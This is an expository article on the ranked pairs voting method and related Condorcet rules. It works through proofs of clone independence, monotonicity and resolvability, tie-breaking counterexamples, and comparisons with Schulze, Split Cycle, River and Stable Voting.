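Tideman's printed formula for dominance compares only the largest overruled majorities, which leaves all 20 rankings undominated. But in his proofs he compares rankings at the largest margin on which they differ, which matches the algorithm. Lamboray (2009) proves that ranked pairs selects the best rankings under a comparison of this kind, called "DiscriMin", which refines the one that defines prudent orders.

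To see why the definitions agree, suppose that R survives the algorithm's eliminations and S does not. The algorithm eliminates S when it accepts a win that S contradicts. R and S agree on every earlier win in the list, because both contain the accepted wins and contradict the skipped ones. The algorithm skips a win only if no surviving ranking contains it. The win that eliminates S therefore has the largest margin on which the two rankings differ, and R contains it, so S does not dominate R. If S also survives, R and S differ only on tied pairs, so neither dominates the other.

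Conversely, suppose no ranking dominates R. Among wins with the same margin, let the count start with those that R follows. For R to drop out, the count would have to accept a win that R overrules, and some surviving ranking S would contain that win. R and S would agree on all larger wins and on every win of the same size that R follows, so S would dominate R, which contradicts the assumption. R therefore survives, and the algorithm can produce it.

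### Why clones stay together

Clones have equal margins against each outsider. Tideman's proof of clone independence assumes that no two candidates tie head to head and that two wins have the same margin only if the equality results from clones. The election above meets these conditions, since its only equal margins are those of v, w and x against y and against z. Ties and other equal margins become rare as the number of voters grows, and Holliday and Pacuit note that the proportion of profiles in which all margins differ approaches 1.

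The formal condition assumed in Tideman's proof allows equal margins between different pairs within one clone set. But if three clones beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, there are three undominated rankings, and the proof requires exactly one. The stricter condition in his introduction excludes this case.

The first step of the proof is to show that an undominated ranking never puts an outsider between two clones. Suppose a ranking has clone c, then some outsiders, then clone d. Among these outsiders, let b be the one whose contest with the clones has the largest margin, whoever won it. If the clones beat b, moving d up to just below c changes only d's order relative to these outsiders. The new ranking agrees with the result that has the largest margin among those affected, so it dominates the old one. If b beat the clones, moving c down to just above d has the same effect.

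This step needs the assumption about ties for two reasons. The largest margin must not be zero, and the clones must not beat one of these outsiders and lose to another by that same margin. Otherwise moving a clone would gain one majority and lose an equal one. Tideman gives an example with three ballots, wxyz, xyzw and zywx, where y and z are clones and every margin is 1. Both clones beat w and lose to x, and the ranking zwxy is undominated even though w and x separate y and z.

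Next, the proof shows that there is only one undominated ranking. Let R be a ranking that the algorithm produces, and S any other ranking. Because S does not dominate R, R follows at least one of the largest majorities on which they differ. By assumption, other wins can have the same margin only because of clones, so those wins differ only in which member of a clone set takes part. R keeps clones together, so it follows all of these majorities and therefore dominates S. The assumption excludes equal margins between unrelated pairs, where R might follow one majority and S the other. It also excludes two rankings that differ only on tied pairs.

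Finally, suppose that one clone, c, withdraws. The remaining margins don't change, so the smaller election still meets the assumption and has a single undominated ranking, S, which keeps the remaining clones together. Let R be the undominated ranking before c withdrew. We claim that R and S put the outsiders in the same order and each outsider on the same side of the clones.

Suppose they don't. Let T be the ranking made from S by putting c back beside the other clones and arranging the whole clone set in R's order. R dominates T, because R dominates every other ranking of the full election. R and T order the clones the same way, so they differ only on pairs that include an outsider. Now let R′ be the ranking made from R by removing c and arranging the remaining clones in S's order. R′ and S differ on the same pairs as R and T, except those that include c. Each pair of c and an outsider has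 a counterpart with another clone in place of c, with the same margin and the same order in each ranking. The largest margin among the pairs on which the rankings differ is therefore unchanged, and R′ follows the majority there. So R′ dominates S, which is impossible because S is undominated.

So if an outsider ranked first before c withdrew, the same outsider ranks first afterwards, and if a clone ranked first, one of the remaining clones does afterwards. Both conditions of clone independence therefore hold. The argument also works in reverse, so it covers adding a clone. Only the order among the clones can change, as when x overtook v after w withdrew. This last step needs the assumption only because the earlier two use it to establish a unique ranking that keeps clones together.

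Tideman saw no good reason why ties should matter, and conjectured that ranked pairs was independent of clones even when ties occur. He had searched for a counterexample without success, but two years later he and Zavist published one.

### The Condorcet criterion, monotonicity and resolvability

The other three proofs don't need any assumption about ties. For the Condorcet criterion, let D be a group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it. If a ranking has an outsider directly above a member of D, swapping the two changes only that pair's order and makes it agree with the majority, so the original ranking is dominated. An undominated ranking therefore has no outsider directly above a member of D, which means the whole group is at the top. If there is a Condorcet winner, D can be that candidate alone, who is then the only winner. In other elections the argument applies to the Smith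 set, so ranked pairs always elects one of its members. Tideman notes that everyone else can be ignored when finding the winner.

Most real elections seem to have a Condorcet winner. Aazami and Bray (2025), in *Ranked Pairs Minimizes the p-Norm as p → ∞*, cite a study of 147 American elections without a majority winner, all but one of which had a Condorcet winner, and a survey of over 300 elections that found only two exceptions. Cycles are much more common in models that treat all candidates as equally popular. With many voters, such a model produces a Condorcet winner about 91 percent of the time with three candidates, 75 percent with five and 51 percent with ten.

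To show monotonicity, suppose that z wins, so that some undominated ranking R has z at the top, and that a voter then moves z up. The margins of z against other candidates can only rise, and no other margin changes. Wherever R and any other ranking S disagree about z, R puts z higher. The change can therefore only enlarge the majorities that R follows and S overrules, and shrink those that S follows and R overrules. Since S did not dominate R before, it does not dominate R now. R therefore remains undominated, and z still wins.

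For resolvability, suppose that several candidates tie, choose any one of them, and let R be an undominated ranking with that candidate at the top. Add one ballot identical to R. Every majority that R follows grows by 1, every majority that it overrules shrinks by 1, and every tied pair now has a majority that agrees with R. Let S be any other ranking. Before the extra ballot, S did not dominate R, so either R followed at least one majority of the largest size on which they differed, or they differed only on tied pairs. In both cases, R now follows every majority of the largest size on which they differ. R therefore dominates every other ranking, and its top candidate wins alone.

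Adding an abc ballot to the nine-voter cycle gives margins of 4, 4 and 2, and the Schwartz rule still produces a tie. Ranked pairs accepts the two wins by 4, skips c's win over a by 2, and elects a.

### Why larger majorities take priority

Under ranked pairs, one majority can outweigh any number of smaller ones. In the 48-voter election where Kemeny's rule failed clone independence, ranked pairs first accepts the wins of the clones v and w over x, each by 18, and then x's wins over the clones y and z, each by 16. It skips the four wins of y and z over v and w, each by 14, because they would create cycles with the wins already accepted. So v wins. The overruled margins add up to 56, compared with 32 under Kemeny's rule, but v still wins if w withdraws or if both w and z do, whereas Kemeny's winner changes each time.

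Tideman admits that this priority might seem inappropriate, but writes that "it seems to be required" if a rule based on margins is to be independent of clones. The same election suggests why. If each of its two clone pairs grew to *m* members, there would be *m* wins by 16 but *m*² wins by 14. Unless a win by 16 had priority over any number of wins by 14, a faction could nominate enough clones to outweigh it.

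However, Tideman gave no proof, and his remark is too broad. The Schwartz rule depends only on margins and is independent of clones, but it gives larger majorities no priority. It isn't resolvable, so limiting the remark to resolvable rules might correct it, but Tideman did not state that restriction.

The claim can be made precise for rules that add up a penalty for each overruled majority. Aazami and Bray raise the margin of each overruled majority to a power *p*, add up the results, and choose the ranking with the lowest total. With *p* = 1 this is Kemeny's rule. Higher powers give larger margins more weight. For example, when *p* = 9, a margin of 6 outweighs five margins of 5 together. Aazami and Bray prove that if all margins are distinct and nonzero, this method gives the ranked pairs ranking once *p* is large enough, though the value needed depends on the election.

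No fixed value of *p* guarantees clone independence. In the enlarged 48-voter election, the penalty for overruling the wins by 14 is *m*² × 14ᵖ, and the penalty for overruling those by 16 is *m* × 16ᵖ. The first penalty is lower only if *m* is less than (8/7)ᵖ. With *p* = 6 this limit is about 2.2, so the winner comes from v's group if each clone set has two members, but from y's group if each has three. A higher *p* raises the limit, but the clone sets can always be made large enough to exceed it.

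Aazami and Bray also show that powers are the only continuous cost functions that never fall as the margin grows and that give the same ranking when every margin is multiplied by the same number. Every fixed rule in that family therefore fails clone independence, which is possible only in the limit, where each majority outweighs all the smaller ones together. This strongly supports Tideman's remark, but a rule based on margins need not add up costs.

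Giving larger defeats priority over smaller ones is also not sufficient for clone independence. Minimax does this too, since it ranks a candidate with one defeat by 10 below a candidate with any number of defeats by 9, but it can violate clone independence when there are three clones. Tideman comments that ranked pairs applies the same preference more systematically.

The priority also has a price, which is visible in an example that Aazami and Bray use to explain the algorithm. These are the head-to-head wins:

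| Margin | Win | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | a over c | accept |
| 9 | c over d | accept |
| 7 | d over a | skip |
| 5 | b over c | accept |
| 3 | b over d | accept |
| 1 | a over b | accept |

The ranking is abcd, so a wins despite losing to d by 7. Ranked pairs disregards that defeat because a beat c, and c beat d, by even more. Candidate b loses only to a, by a single vote, and would be the Condorcet winner if one voter who ranks a just above b swapped them. Minimax elects b, and somebody who judges candidates by how close they come to beating everyone will think b has the better claim.

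Tideman thought a simpler count than ranked pairs might be worth the small loss of clone independence for all but the most sophisticated electorates. He considered it extremely improbable that clones would cause minimax to fail in an election.

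## What happens to clone independence when majorities are tied?

When wins have equal margins, Tideman's original version of ranked pairs tries them in every order. In some orders, the method can accept one clone's win over an outsider but skip the other clone's equal win over the same outsider, which may leave the outsider ranked between the clones.

Separating clones does not by itself violate clone independence. In Tideman's example with the ballots wxyz, xyzw and zywx, where y and z are clones, all four candidates tie. If either clone withdraws, the other three still tie, so clone independence holds. A counterexample also needs a candidate who is not a clone and who can win only when the clones are separated.

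### The counterexample

Zavist and Tideman found one with nine voters and seven candidates, of whom b and b' are clones:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | d, e, b, b', f, a, c |
| 2 | e, b, b', f, c, a, d |
| 3 | b, b', f, c, a, d, e |
| 4 | c, f, a, d, e, b, b' |
| 5 | d, c, a, e, b, b', f |
| 6 | a, b', b, c, d, e, f |
| 7 | a, c, b', b, d, e, f |
| 8 | f, e, a, c, b', b, d |
| 9 | f, e, b', b, d, c, a |

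Ten of the head-to-head wins have a margin of 3: a, c and the clones b and b' each beat d, d beats e, e beats both clones, both clones beat f, and f beats a. The other eleven have a margin of 1. Among these, a beats both clones, both clones beat c, and c beats a.

The easiest way to see who can win under ranked pairs is to look at stacks, the rankings the method can produce. If a stack places a candidate above a rival who beat them, the candidate must "attain" that rival through a chain of wins down the ranking, each at least as large as the defeat.

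A stack with a at the top has to overrule a's defeats by f and c. Overruling f's win requires a chain of wins by 3 from a down to f. Every such chain runs through d, then e, then one of the clones, so a clone must be below e. Overruling c's win requires a chain from a down to c, and its last step must come from b, b' or f, the only candidates who beat c. Nobody beats c by 3, so d cannot attain c and must be below it. Since f is below d, f is also below c and cannot supply the last step. So a clone must also be above c, and hence above d and e.

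One clone cannot be in both places, but two can. The ranking a, b, c, d, e, b', f is a stack, and so is the same ranking with the clones exchanged. To produce the former, the count must take some of the ten tied wins before others:

| Win by 3 | Must come after | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| a over d, b over d, d over e, e over b', b' over f | – | accept |
| f over a | a over d, d over e, e over b', b' over f | skip |
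| e over b | b over d, d over e | skip |
| b' over d | d over e, e over b' | skip |
| c over d, b over f | – | accept |

This leaves only the order of a, b and c open. They form a cycle in which each win is by 1, and a comes first if c's win over a is considered last.

If b' withdraws, a can avoid the defeat by f only in an order that puts b below e. Two rankings then remain, a > c > d > e > b > f and c > a > d > e > b > f, and c beats a by 1, so the ranking with c on top is selected. The tied winners are b, c, e and f without b', and a, b, b', c, e and f with it. Since a is not a clone of b' but is a tied winner only when b' runs, ranked pairs violates clone independence.

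Zavist and Tideman prove a limit on this violation. An outsider who wins when only one of the clones runs also wins when all of them run. Extra clones can therefore add outsiders to the tied winners but cannot remove any.

The example depends on the clones beating d by exactly as much as they lose to e, not on the ten-way tie. If all the other margins outside the clone set were different but in a suitable order, a would still win only when b' is on the ballot.

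### An impartial tie-breaker

Zavist and Tideman's repair uses one voter's ballot, with any ties on it resolved at random, to settle every tie in the count. If two candidates have a margin of zero, the one this voter ranks higher counts as the winner. Pairs with equal margins are ordered first by the candidate the voter ranks higher in each pair, and then by the other candidate. For example, the ballot xyz gives the order xy, xz, yz.

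This order is "impartial", which means that if it puts {w, z} ahead of {x, z}, it also puts {w, y} ahead of {x, y}, for any y and z. The counterexample depends on treating the clones differently. For b to finish above d and e, {b, d} must come before {b, e}, but for b' to finish below them, {b', e} must come before {b', d}. No impartial order does both, so a cannot win.

On the nine ballots above, b wins if the tie-breaker is voter 1, 4 or 5, c wins if it is voter 2, 8 or 9, and e wins if it is voter 3, 6 or 7. The results are the same if b' withdraws.

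The voter whose ranking breaks ties may dislike the result. Voter 6 ranks a first, so all of a's contests are considered before the others, including its defeat by f. Once that defeat is accepted, a cannot win, and the winner is e, whom voter 6 ranks sixth of seven.

### Why clones then stay together

The proof relies on the fact that the rankings ranked pairs can produce are exactly the stacks. Suppose the algorithm puts x above y although y beat x. It must have skipped y's win because a chain of accepted wins already led from x to y. The algorithm takes larger wins first, so every win in that chain is at least as large as y's, and x therefore attains y. Conversely, every stack results from some tie-breaking order, namely one that puts the wins the stack follows ahead of equal wins that the stack overrules.

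Suppose that an impartial tie-breaker produces a ranking in which some outsiders separate two clones, with c₁ above them and c₂ below. Let b be the one of these outsiders whose contest with c₂ is counted first. Since the tie-breaker is impartial and the clones have equal margins against each outsider, b's contest with c₁ is also counted before the other separating outsiders' contests with c₁.

When the count reaches b and c₂, it can overrule the majority only if a chain already leads from b down to c₂. The last step of that chain would be a contest between c₂ and another of these outsiders, but no such contest has been counted yet. So b did not lose to c₂. By the same reasoning, c₁ did not lose to b. Because c₁ and c₂ have the same margin against b, that margin must be zero, and the tie-breaker's ballot decided both contests. That ballot would have to rank c₁ above b and b above c₂, which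 is impossible because c₁ and c₂ are clones.

Zavist and Tideman then replace the clones, now adjacent, with a single candidate. This preserves chains of wins, so a stack that keeps the clones together becomes a stack of the smaller election with the other candidates in the same order. Conversely, replacing the single candidate with any stack of the clones turns a stack of the smaller election into a stack of the original one.

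This matches the possible rankings before and after a clone withdraws, but a given tie-breaker must also select matching rankings. The paper leaves this step implicit. It holds because, in the order built from a ballot, a contest between two outsiders never separates two clones' contests with the same outsider. A withdrawal therefore cannot change which group of contests has priority.

### What each version costs

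| How the count handles equal margins | Anonymous | Neutral | Independent of clones | Finding all winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try every order | yes | yes | no | NP-hard |
| Use one order fixed in advance | yes | no | no | fast |
| Use one designated voter's ballot | no | yes | yes | fast |
| Use each voter's ballot in turn and combine the winners | yes | yes | yes | fast |

Trying every order quickly becomes impractical, since the ten wins by 3 alone can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Brill and Fischer prove that deciding whether a given candidate wins is NP-complete, so a method that was fast in every case would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

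Their proof translates a logical formula into an election. Each variable becomes four candidates, T, T', F and F', in a cycle where T beats F' by 4, F' beats F by 2, F beats T' by 4 and T' beats T by 2. The count always accepts the wins by 4, so it can accept T' over T or F' over F, but not both, and this choice makes the variable true or false.

A clause is a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold. Each clause of the formula becomes a candidate who beats a special candidate d by 2 and loses by 2 to every T or F candidate that would satisfy it. Since d beats every T' and F' by 2, d can overrule its defeat by a clause only through a chain such as d, T', T, clause. So d wins if and only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole formula.

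Brill and Fischer also show that finding one winner is easy, by running the count with any tie-breaking order, and so is checking whether a given ranking is a stack. It is difficult to establish that a candidate does not win under any order.

Most computational studies fix one tie-breaking order in advance, which sacrifices neutrality because the order picks the winner when two voters disagree about two candidates. Adding a clone can also change the winner. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates x, y, y' and another ranks them y, y', x, and the fixed order breaks ties in favour of y' over x and x over y. Without y', x wins. With y' on the ballot, y beats y' by 2 and y' counts as beating x, so y wins.

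Using a designated voter's ballot to break ties avoids both problems, but the rule no longer treats all voters equally. If voter 1 were the tie-breaker in the nine-voter election, exchanging the ballots of voters 1 and 2 would change the winner from b to c.

This version also violates monotonicity. Suppose that five voters submit xyz, yzx, zxy, zxy and yxz, and the last is the tie-breaker. Then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by 1. The ballot yxz puts z's win over x last, so the count skips it and x wins. If the tie-breaker moves x to the top, x beats y by 3, and {x, z} comes before {y, z} in the tie-breaking order. The count then accepts z's win over x and skips y's win over z, so z, the tie-breaker's last choice, wins instead of x.

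Holliday and Pacuit report that Tideman suggested restoring anonymity by electing every candidate who wins with at least one voter as the tie-breaker. In the nine-voter election, these are b, c and e. The combined rule is still clone independent because clone independence holds for each tie-breaker separately. Computing the winners takes only one count per voter. In the five-voter example, x remains a winner after the promotion because using the yzx ballot as the tie-breaker still elects x, but one example doesn't show that the combined rule is always monotonic.

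### Lotteries

As with instant-runoff voting, a lottery with equal chances among the tied candidates would reward a faction for nominating clones. With the ballots wxyz, xyzw and zywx, the clones y and z together have a two in four chance of winning, but if z withdraws, y has a one in three chance.

If a randomly drawn ballot decides instead, as Tideman proposed, w, x and z each have a one-in-three chance, and if z withdraws, y gets z's chance. Since every voter ranks clones together, the number of clones in the tie doesn't affect whether a voter's favourite among the tied candidates is a clone.

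However, the 1989 counterexample still holds when a ballot is drawn after the count. With b' running, a has two chances in nine of winning, because a is among the tied winners and voters 6 and 7 rank a first, but a has no chance without b'.

Drawing the ballot before the count and using it as the impartial tie-breaker solves this, because each possible draw gives the same result with or without b'. Brill and Fischer point out that this procedure is also fast and treats all voters equally and all candidates equally. However, it again fails monotonicity. In the five-voter example, moving x to the top of the yxz ballot cuts x's chance of winning from two in five to one in five.

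### How often exact ties occur

Xia (2020), in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, proves that if voters choose all rankings with equal probability, the chance of a two-way tie under ranked pairs is proportional to 1/√*n* for *n* voters, so a hundred times as many voters make such a tie about ten times rarer. The chance that two given margins coincide falls at the same rate. The counterexample needs one such coincidence, but it also needs exact clones and a suitable cycle. If opinion is lopsided enough, the chance of a tie falls exponentially instead.

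Xia also examined 307 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Ranked pairs and minimax each produced a tie in 6.8 percent of them, compared with 4.6 percent for plurality and 7.5 percent for instant-runoff voting. Some of the sets have more candidates than voters, and Xia warns against using the data to draw conclusions about presidential elections.

The NP-hardness result is also less of an obstacle than it sounds. Brill and Fischer expect few equal margins when voters greatly outnumber candidates, which would leave few tie-breaking orders to try. A search program that considers every way of breaking ties can finish the ranked pairs counts for the 307 PrefLib profiles in an hour.

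## Do other rules satisfy the same criteria?

Tideman allowed that other rules might satisfy the Condorcet criterion, monotonicity, resolvability and clone independence, but he conjectured that ranked pairs is the only one that is also anonymous, neutral and dependent on margins alone. The conjecture interested him because it parallels a result for two-candidate elections, where majority rule is the only rule that is anonymous, neutral, monotonic and resolvable. If it were true, any other extension of majority rule to more candidates would have to give up dependence on margins alone, the Condorcet criterion or clone independence.

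The conjecture is false because the method Markus Schulze proposed in 1997 has every listed property and sometimes elects a different candidate. Three newer rules, Split Cycle, Stable Voting and River, also resolve cycles by comparing margins.

If no two margins are equal, all five rules elect the same candidate whenever there is a Condorcet winner or a cycle of only three candidates. Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Stable Voting*, found a cycle of this kind in the 2007 council election for the Govan ward of Glasgow. The ward elected four councillors, but the ballots can also be counted under single-winner rules. Stephen Dornan beat John Flanagan by 602 votes, Flanagan beat Allison Hunter by 86, and Hunter beat Dornan by 21. Each of the three beat the other eight candidates. All five rules elect Dornan, whose defeat was the smallest of the three, while plurality and instant-runoff voting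 elect Hunter.

The rules can disagree once the Smith set has four members. These are the margins of the row candidates over the column candidates in an election where everybody loses to somebody:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 4 | 8 | −10 |
| **b** | −4 | – | 12 | 2 |
| **c** | −8 | −12 | – | 6 |
| **d** | 10 | −2 | −6 | – |

Real ballots can produce this table. The ballots abcd and dcab both rank a above b and cancel out on every other pair. A pair of ballots like this adds 2 to one margin without changing the others, so 42 ballots are enough.

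Ranked pairs accepts the wins of b over c, d over a, and a over c. It skips c's win over d by 6, because d already ranks above c through a. It then accepts a's win over b and skips b's win over d. The final ranking is d, a, b, c, so d wins.

### Schulze's method

Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, describes his rule as a slight modification of minimax, and cites simulations in which the two agreed almost 99 percent of the time. Minimax considers only direct defeats, whereas Schulze's method also considers indirect ones:

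1. A path from x to y is a chain of head-to-head wins that starts with x and ends with y.
2. The strength of a path is the smallest margin in it.
3. For every two candidates, compare the strongest path in each direction. If there is no path, its strength is zero.
4. A candidate wins if no rival has a stronger path to them than they have to that rival.

In the example, the strongest paths from the row candidates to the column candidates are:

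| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| **b** | 6 | – | 12 | 6 |
| **c** | 6 | 4 | – | 6 |
| **d** | 10 | 4 | 8 | – |

Only a beats b, by 4, so no path to b can be stronger than 4. But b has a path of strength 6 or more to every other candidate. For instance, b beats c by 12, c beats d by 6 and d beats a by 10, which gives a path of strength 6 from b to a. Schulze's method therefore elects b.

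Schulze's method and ranked pairs disagree because they treat c's win over d differently. Both rank d above c in the end, despite that win. But Schulze's method still uses the win as a link in b's path to a, whereas ranked pairs does not use a win once it has skipped it.

Schulze also considers other measures of strength, such as the number of voters on the winning side. If every voter ranks all the candidates without ties, a larger margin always means a larger winning side, so the choice makes no difference.

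### Why Schulze's method refutes the conjecture

The method uses only margins and treats all voters and all candidates alike. It satisfies the Condorcet criterion because no path leads to a candidate who never loses. Likewise, no path leads into the Smith set from outside, so the winner always comes from that set.

Monotonicity is also easy to check. If voters move a winner, a, up their ballots, a's margins cannot fall and the margins between other candidates stay the same. This cannot weaken a path from a, which begins with one of a's wins, or strengthen a path to a, which ends with one of a's defeats, so a still wins.

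The Schulze method is clone independent because clones have equal margins against each outsider. As with the chains that define the Schwartz set, a path to or from an outsider never needs more than one clone, since dropping the steps between two clones cannot make the path weaker. An outsider's strongest paths to all the clones are therefore equally strong, and so are the clones' strongest paths to that outsider, so removing one of several clones changes no comparison that involves an outsider.

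Second, the comparisons in step 3 never form a cycle. Suppose a's strongest path to b is stronger than b's to a, and b's strongest path to c is stronger than c's to b. Joining the paths from a to b and from b to c gives a path from a to c that is as strong as the weaker of the two. If c had a path back to a that was at least as strong, then either b could reach a through c, or c could reach b through a, by a path strong enough to contradict one of the two assumptions. So a also comes out ahead of c.

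Because there are no cycles, some clone always comes out level with or ahead of the other clones. That clone wins unless a candidate outside the set comes out ahead of every clone, which doesn't depend on the number of clones. In the 27-ballot election where v, w and x are clones, the clones' path to y has strength 3, and y's path back, through z, has strength 1. The clones therefore come out ahead of y however heavily they lose to one another, and v wins, as under ranked pairs.

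Resolvability takes a little more work. Suppose that a is one of several tied winners. The strongest paths from a to the other candidates can be chosen so that they form a tree. Add one ballot that ranks a first and then ranks the others by the strength of their strongest path back to a, with candidates nearer to a on the tree going first if these strengths are equal. (For this argument, a tie or a loss also counts as a step in a path, with a margin of zero or less.)

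- The new ballot agrees with every win in the tree. If the tree goes from x to y, then x can return to a through y, and this path is at least as strong as y's own. The ballot therefore ranks x above y, and every path from a in the tree gains 1.
- Every path back to a gets weaker. Let k be the strength of x's strongest path to a. Any path from x to a must at some point step from a candidate whose strength is at most k to one whose strength is greater, or to a. That step had a margin of at most k, or else the first candidate would have had a stronger path too. The new ballot ranks the second candidate above the first, which reduces this margin by 1.

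Since a was already at least level with everybody, a now wins alone.

Tideman's conjecture therefore fails. Schulze's method satisfies the conjecture's conditions more fully than ranked pairs does, because it remains independent of clones when margins are equal. The 1989 counterexample showed that Tideman's original version of ranked pairs does not. The repaired versions use individual ballots to break ties, so their results do not depend on the margins alone.

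### Split Cycle

Holliday and Pacuit's Split Cycle rule first identifies the smallest win in every cycle (or wins, if several are equally small), then discards all of these wins at once. The remaining wins count as defeats, and every undefeated candidate wins.

The example has three cycles:

| Cycle | Margins | Discarded win |
|---|---|---|
| a beats c, c beats d, d beats a | 8, 6, 10 | c over d |
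| a beats b, b beats d, d beats a | 4, 2, 10 | b over d |
| a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, d beats a | 4, 12, 6, 10 | a over b |

The remaining wins are b over c, d over a, and a over c. No candidate defeats b or d, so both win. Split Cycle always leaves at least one winner, because if every candidate were defeated, the defeats would contain a cycle, and Split Cycle would have discarded the smallest win in that cycle.

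One can also state the rule in terms of paths. A candidate y defeats x if y beats x and x has no path back to y that is at least as strong as that win. This version makes clone independence easy to prove, because a path never needs to include more than one clone. Removing one of several clones leaves the defeats among outsiders unchanged, and an outsider who defeats one clone defeats them all. Since defeats contain no cycles, at least one clone is undefeated by the others. So some clone wins exactly when no outsider defeats the clones, however many there are.

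The path version also shows that Schulze's method always elects a candidate whom Split Cycle leaves undefeated. A Schulze winner's path to any rival is at least as strong as the rival's path back, and therefore at least as strong as any direct win by that rival. Ranked pairs always elects an undefeated candidate too, because in a stack every overruled win has a chain of equal or larger wins leading from its loser back to its winner. River and Stable Voting also choose from Split Cycle's undefeated candidates.

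Split Cycle is not resolvable. In the example, adding one ballot changes each margin by 1. Successive margins are 2 apart, so the ballot can make two wins equal but cannot reverse their order. When wins tie for smallest in a cycle, Split Cycle discards all of them, so no single ballot can break the tie between b and d.

### River

River works like ranked pairs, but it also skips any win over a candidate who already has an accepted defeat. The candidate with no accepted defeat wins. Jobst Heitzig described the rule on a mailing list in 2004, and Döring, Brill and Heitzig developed its theory in *The River Voting Method* (2025).

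| Margin | Win | Ranked pairs | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | b over c | accept | accept |
| 10 | d over a | accept | accept |
| 8 | a over c | accept | skip, c has already lost |
| 6 | c over d | skip, cycle | accept |
| 4 | a over b | accept | skip, cycle |
| 2 | b over d | skip, cycle | skip, d has already lost |
| | **Winner** | **d** | **b** |

Ranked pairs accepts a's win over c although c has already lost to b. This otherwise redundant win then blocks c's win over d. River skips a's win over c, so it accepts c's win over d, and b wins.

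River accepts exactly one defeat for every candidate except the winner, which produces a tree with a single chain of wins from the winner to each rival. Here the chain b, c, d, a is the reply to anyone who objects that a beat b. Ranked pairs can accept a win for every pair of candidates, so the relevant chain may be hard to find in a large election. In preliminary simulations, Döring and colleagues found that River agrees with ranked pairs and with Schulze's method more often than those two agree with each other.

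During the count, the accepted wins form separate trees, each rooted at a candidate with no accepted loss. River accepts a win of x over y exactly when y is a root and x is in a different tree. Comparing an election that has several clones with one in which a single clone replaces them all shows why clones make no difference. At the start, each clone is the root of its own tree. As long as clones remain roots, their trees together contain the same non-clones as the single clone's tree in the smaller election. A clone's win over another clone can only join two of these trees.

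Suppose the count now reaches an outsider x's wins over the clones, which all have the same margin. There are two possibilities:

- If x is in a clone's tree, the clone at its root stays undefeated and any other clone roots go below x. In the smaller election, River skips x's win over the single clone, because it would complete a cycle.
- If x is in some other tree, every clone root goes below x. In the smaller election, the single clone does too.

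Either way, the two elections still match. River also accepts some clone's win over an outsider exactly when it accepts the single clone's win over that outsider. At the end, either the same outsider is undefeated in both elections or a clone is undefeated in both.

x's wins over the clones are all the same size, and the argument works only if River processes them consecutively. A tie-breaking order based on one voter's ballot ensures this, as it does for ranked pairs.

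### Candidates whom everybody ranks below another

A candidate is Pareto-dominated if every voter ranks some other candidate higher. None of the five rules ever elects such a candidate, but under the other four a Pareto-dominated candidate can change who wins. These 13 ballots show how:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | b, a, c, d |
| 4 | c, d, b, a |
| 3 | d, b, a, c |
| 2 | b, d, a, c |

All 13 voters rank b above a. If a does not run, b beats c by 5, c beats d by 3 and d beats b by 1, and all five rules elect b. If a runs, a beats c by 5 and d beats a by 5. Ranked pairs accepts both wins, which create a chain from d to c, so it skips c's win over d. It then accepts d's win over b, and d wins.

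Seven of the 13 voters prefer d to b. They could get d elected instead of b by nominating a, even though they too rank a below b. Clone independence doesn't prevent this, because two voters rank d between b and a, so a and b are not clones. A faction can easily find such a candidate, since it needs only a copy of an existing one with some change that nobody likes.

River elects b with or without a. It accepts b's win over a first, so it skips d's win over a, and no chain leads from d to c. Split Cycle elects only b when a doesn't run, but elects both b and d when a runs. Schulze's method and Stable Voting elect b in both cases in this example, but Döring and colleagues give five-candidate elections in which these two rules also change their winner when a Pareto-dominated candidate withdraws.

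They prove that River never does so. Suppose every voter ranks y above x, and no two margins are equal. The win of y over x has the largest possible margin, so River accepts it first. Now consider any win of x over a third candidate, z. Everybody who ranks x above z also ranks y above z, so y's win over z is larger and comes earlier. After that, one of two things must be true:

- z has already lost an accepted contest, so River skips x's win.
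- River skipped y's win because a chain already led from z to y. Since y beat x, the chain continues to x, and x's win over z would complete a cycle, so River skips it too.

Either way, River accepts none of x's wins. Candidate x therefore cannot block any win between the other candidates, so the rest of the tree is the same if x withdraws. The proof still works with ties if River considers y's wins before x's wins of the same size. Ordering tied wins by one voter's ballot guarantees this, so the same tie-breaker gives River both this property and clone independence.

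### River with every tie-breaking order

Instead of using a tie-breaking ballot, a rule can elect every candidate who wins under at least one order of the equal wins. For ranked pairs, finding these winners is NP-complete. *Conquering the Multiverse* (Malanowski 2024), a thesis put online in December 2025, proves that a computer can always find them quickly for River. To test a candidate, the method first finds the wins that River could accept under some order. It then builds a tree of the strongest paths from the candidate through these wins, places the wins in the tree ahead of others of the same size, and runs River once. The candidate wins this count exactly when they win under some order.

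In *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method*, Döring, Malanowski and Neubert (2026) find all the winners in a single pass. Their algorithm goes through the wins from largest to smallest, tracking which ones River could accept and which candidates lose under every tie-breaking order. River's extra condition makes this possible because once a candidate is certain to have an accepted defeat, the algorithm can ignore all smaller wins over that candidate. Under ranked pairs, those wins could still affect later decisions.

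This version treats all voters and all candidates alike, but the proof of clone independence does not extend to it because some of the orders place other wins between an outsider's equal wins over two clones. Döring, Brill and Heitzig give a counterexample for one such order.

### Stable Voting

Holliday and Pacuit designed Stable Voting around a principle about new candidates. If a would win without b, and a beats b head to head, then a should still win when b runs, unless somebody else has the same kind of claim. The rule applies itself to smaller and smaller elections:

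1. If only one candidate is running, that candidate wins.
2. Otherwise, list every match of x against y, including those that x loses, from the largest margin for x to the smallest.
3. Elect x from the first match on the list in which x would win if y withdrew. Ignore any match in which y defeats x in Split Cycle's sense.

To apply this to the example, one needs the winner after each possible withdrawal:

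| Withdrawn | Result among the other three | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| a | b beats c and d | b |
| b | cycle, and d has the smallest defeat, by 6 | d |
| c | cycle, and d has the smallest defeat, by 2 | d |
| d | a beats b and c | a |

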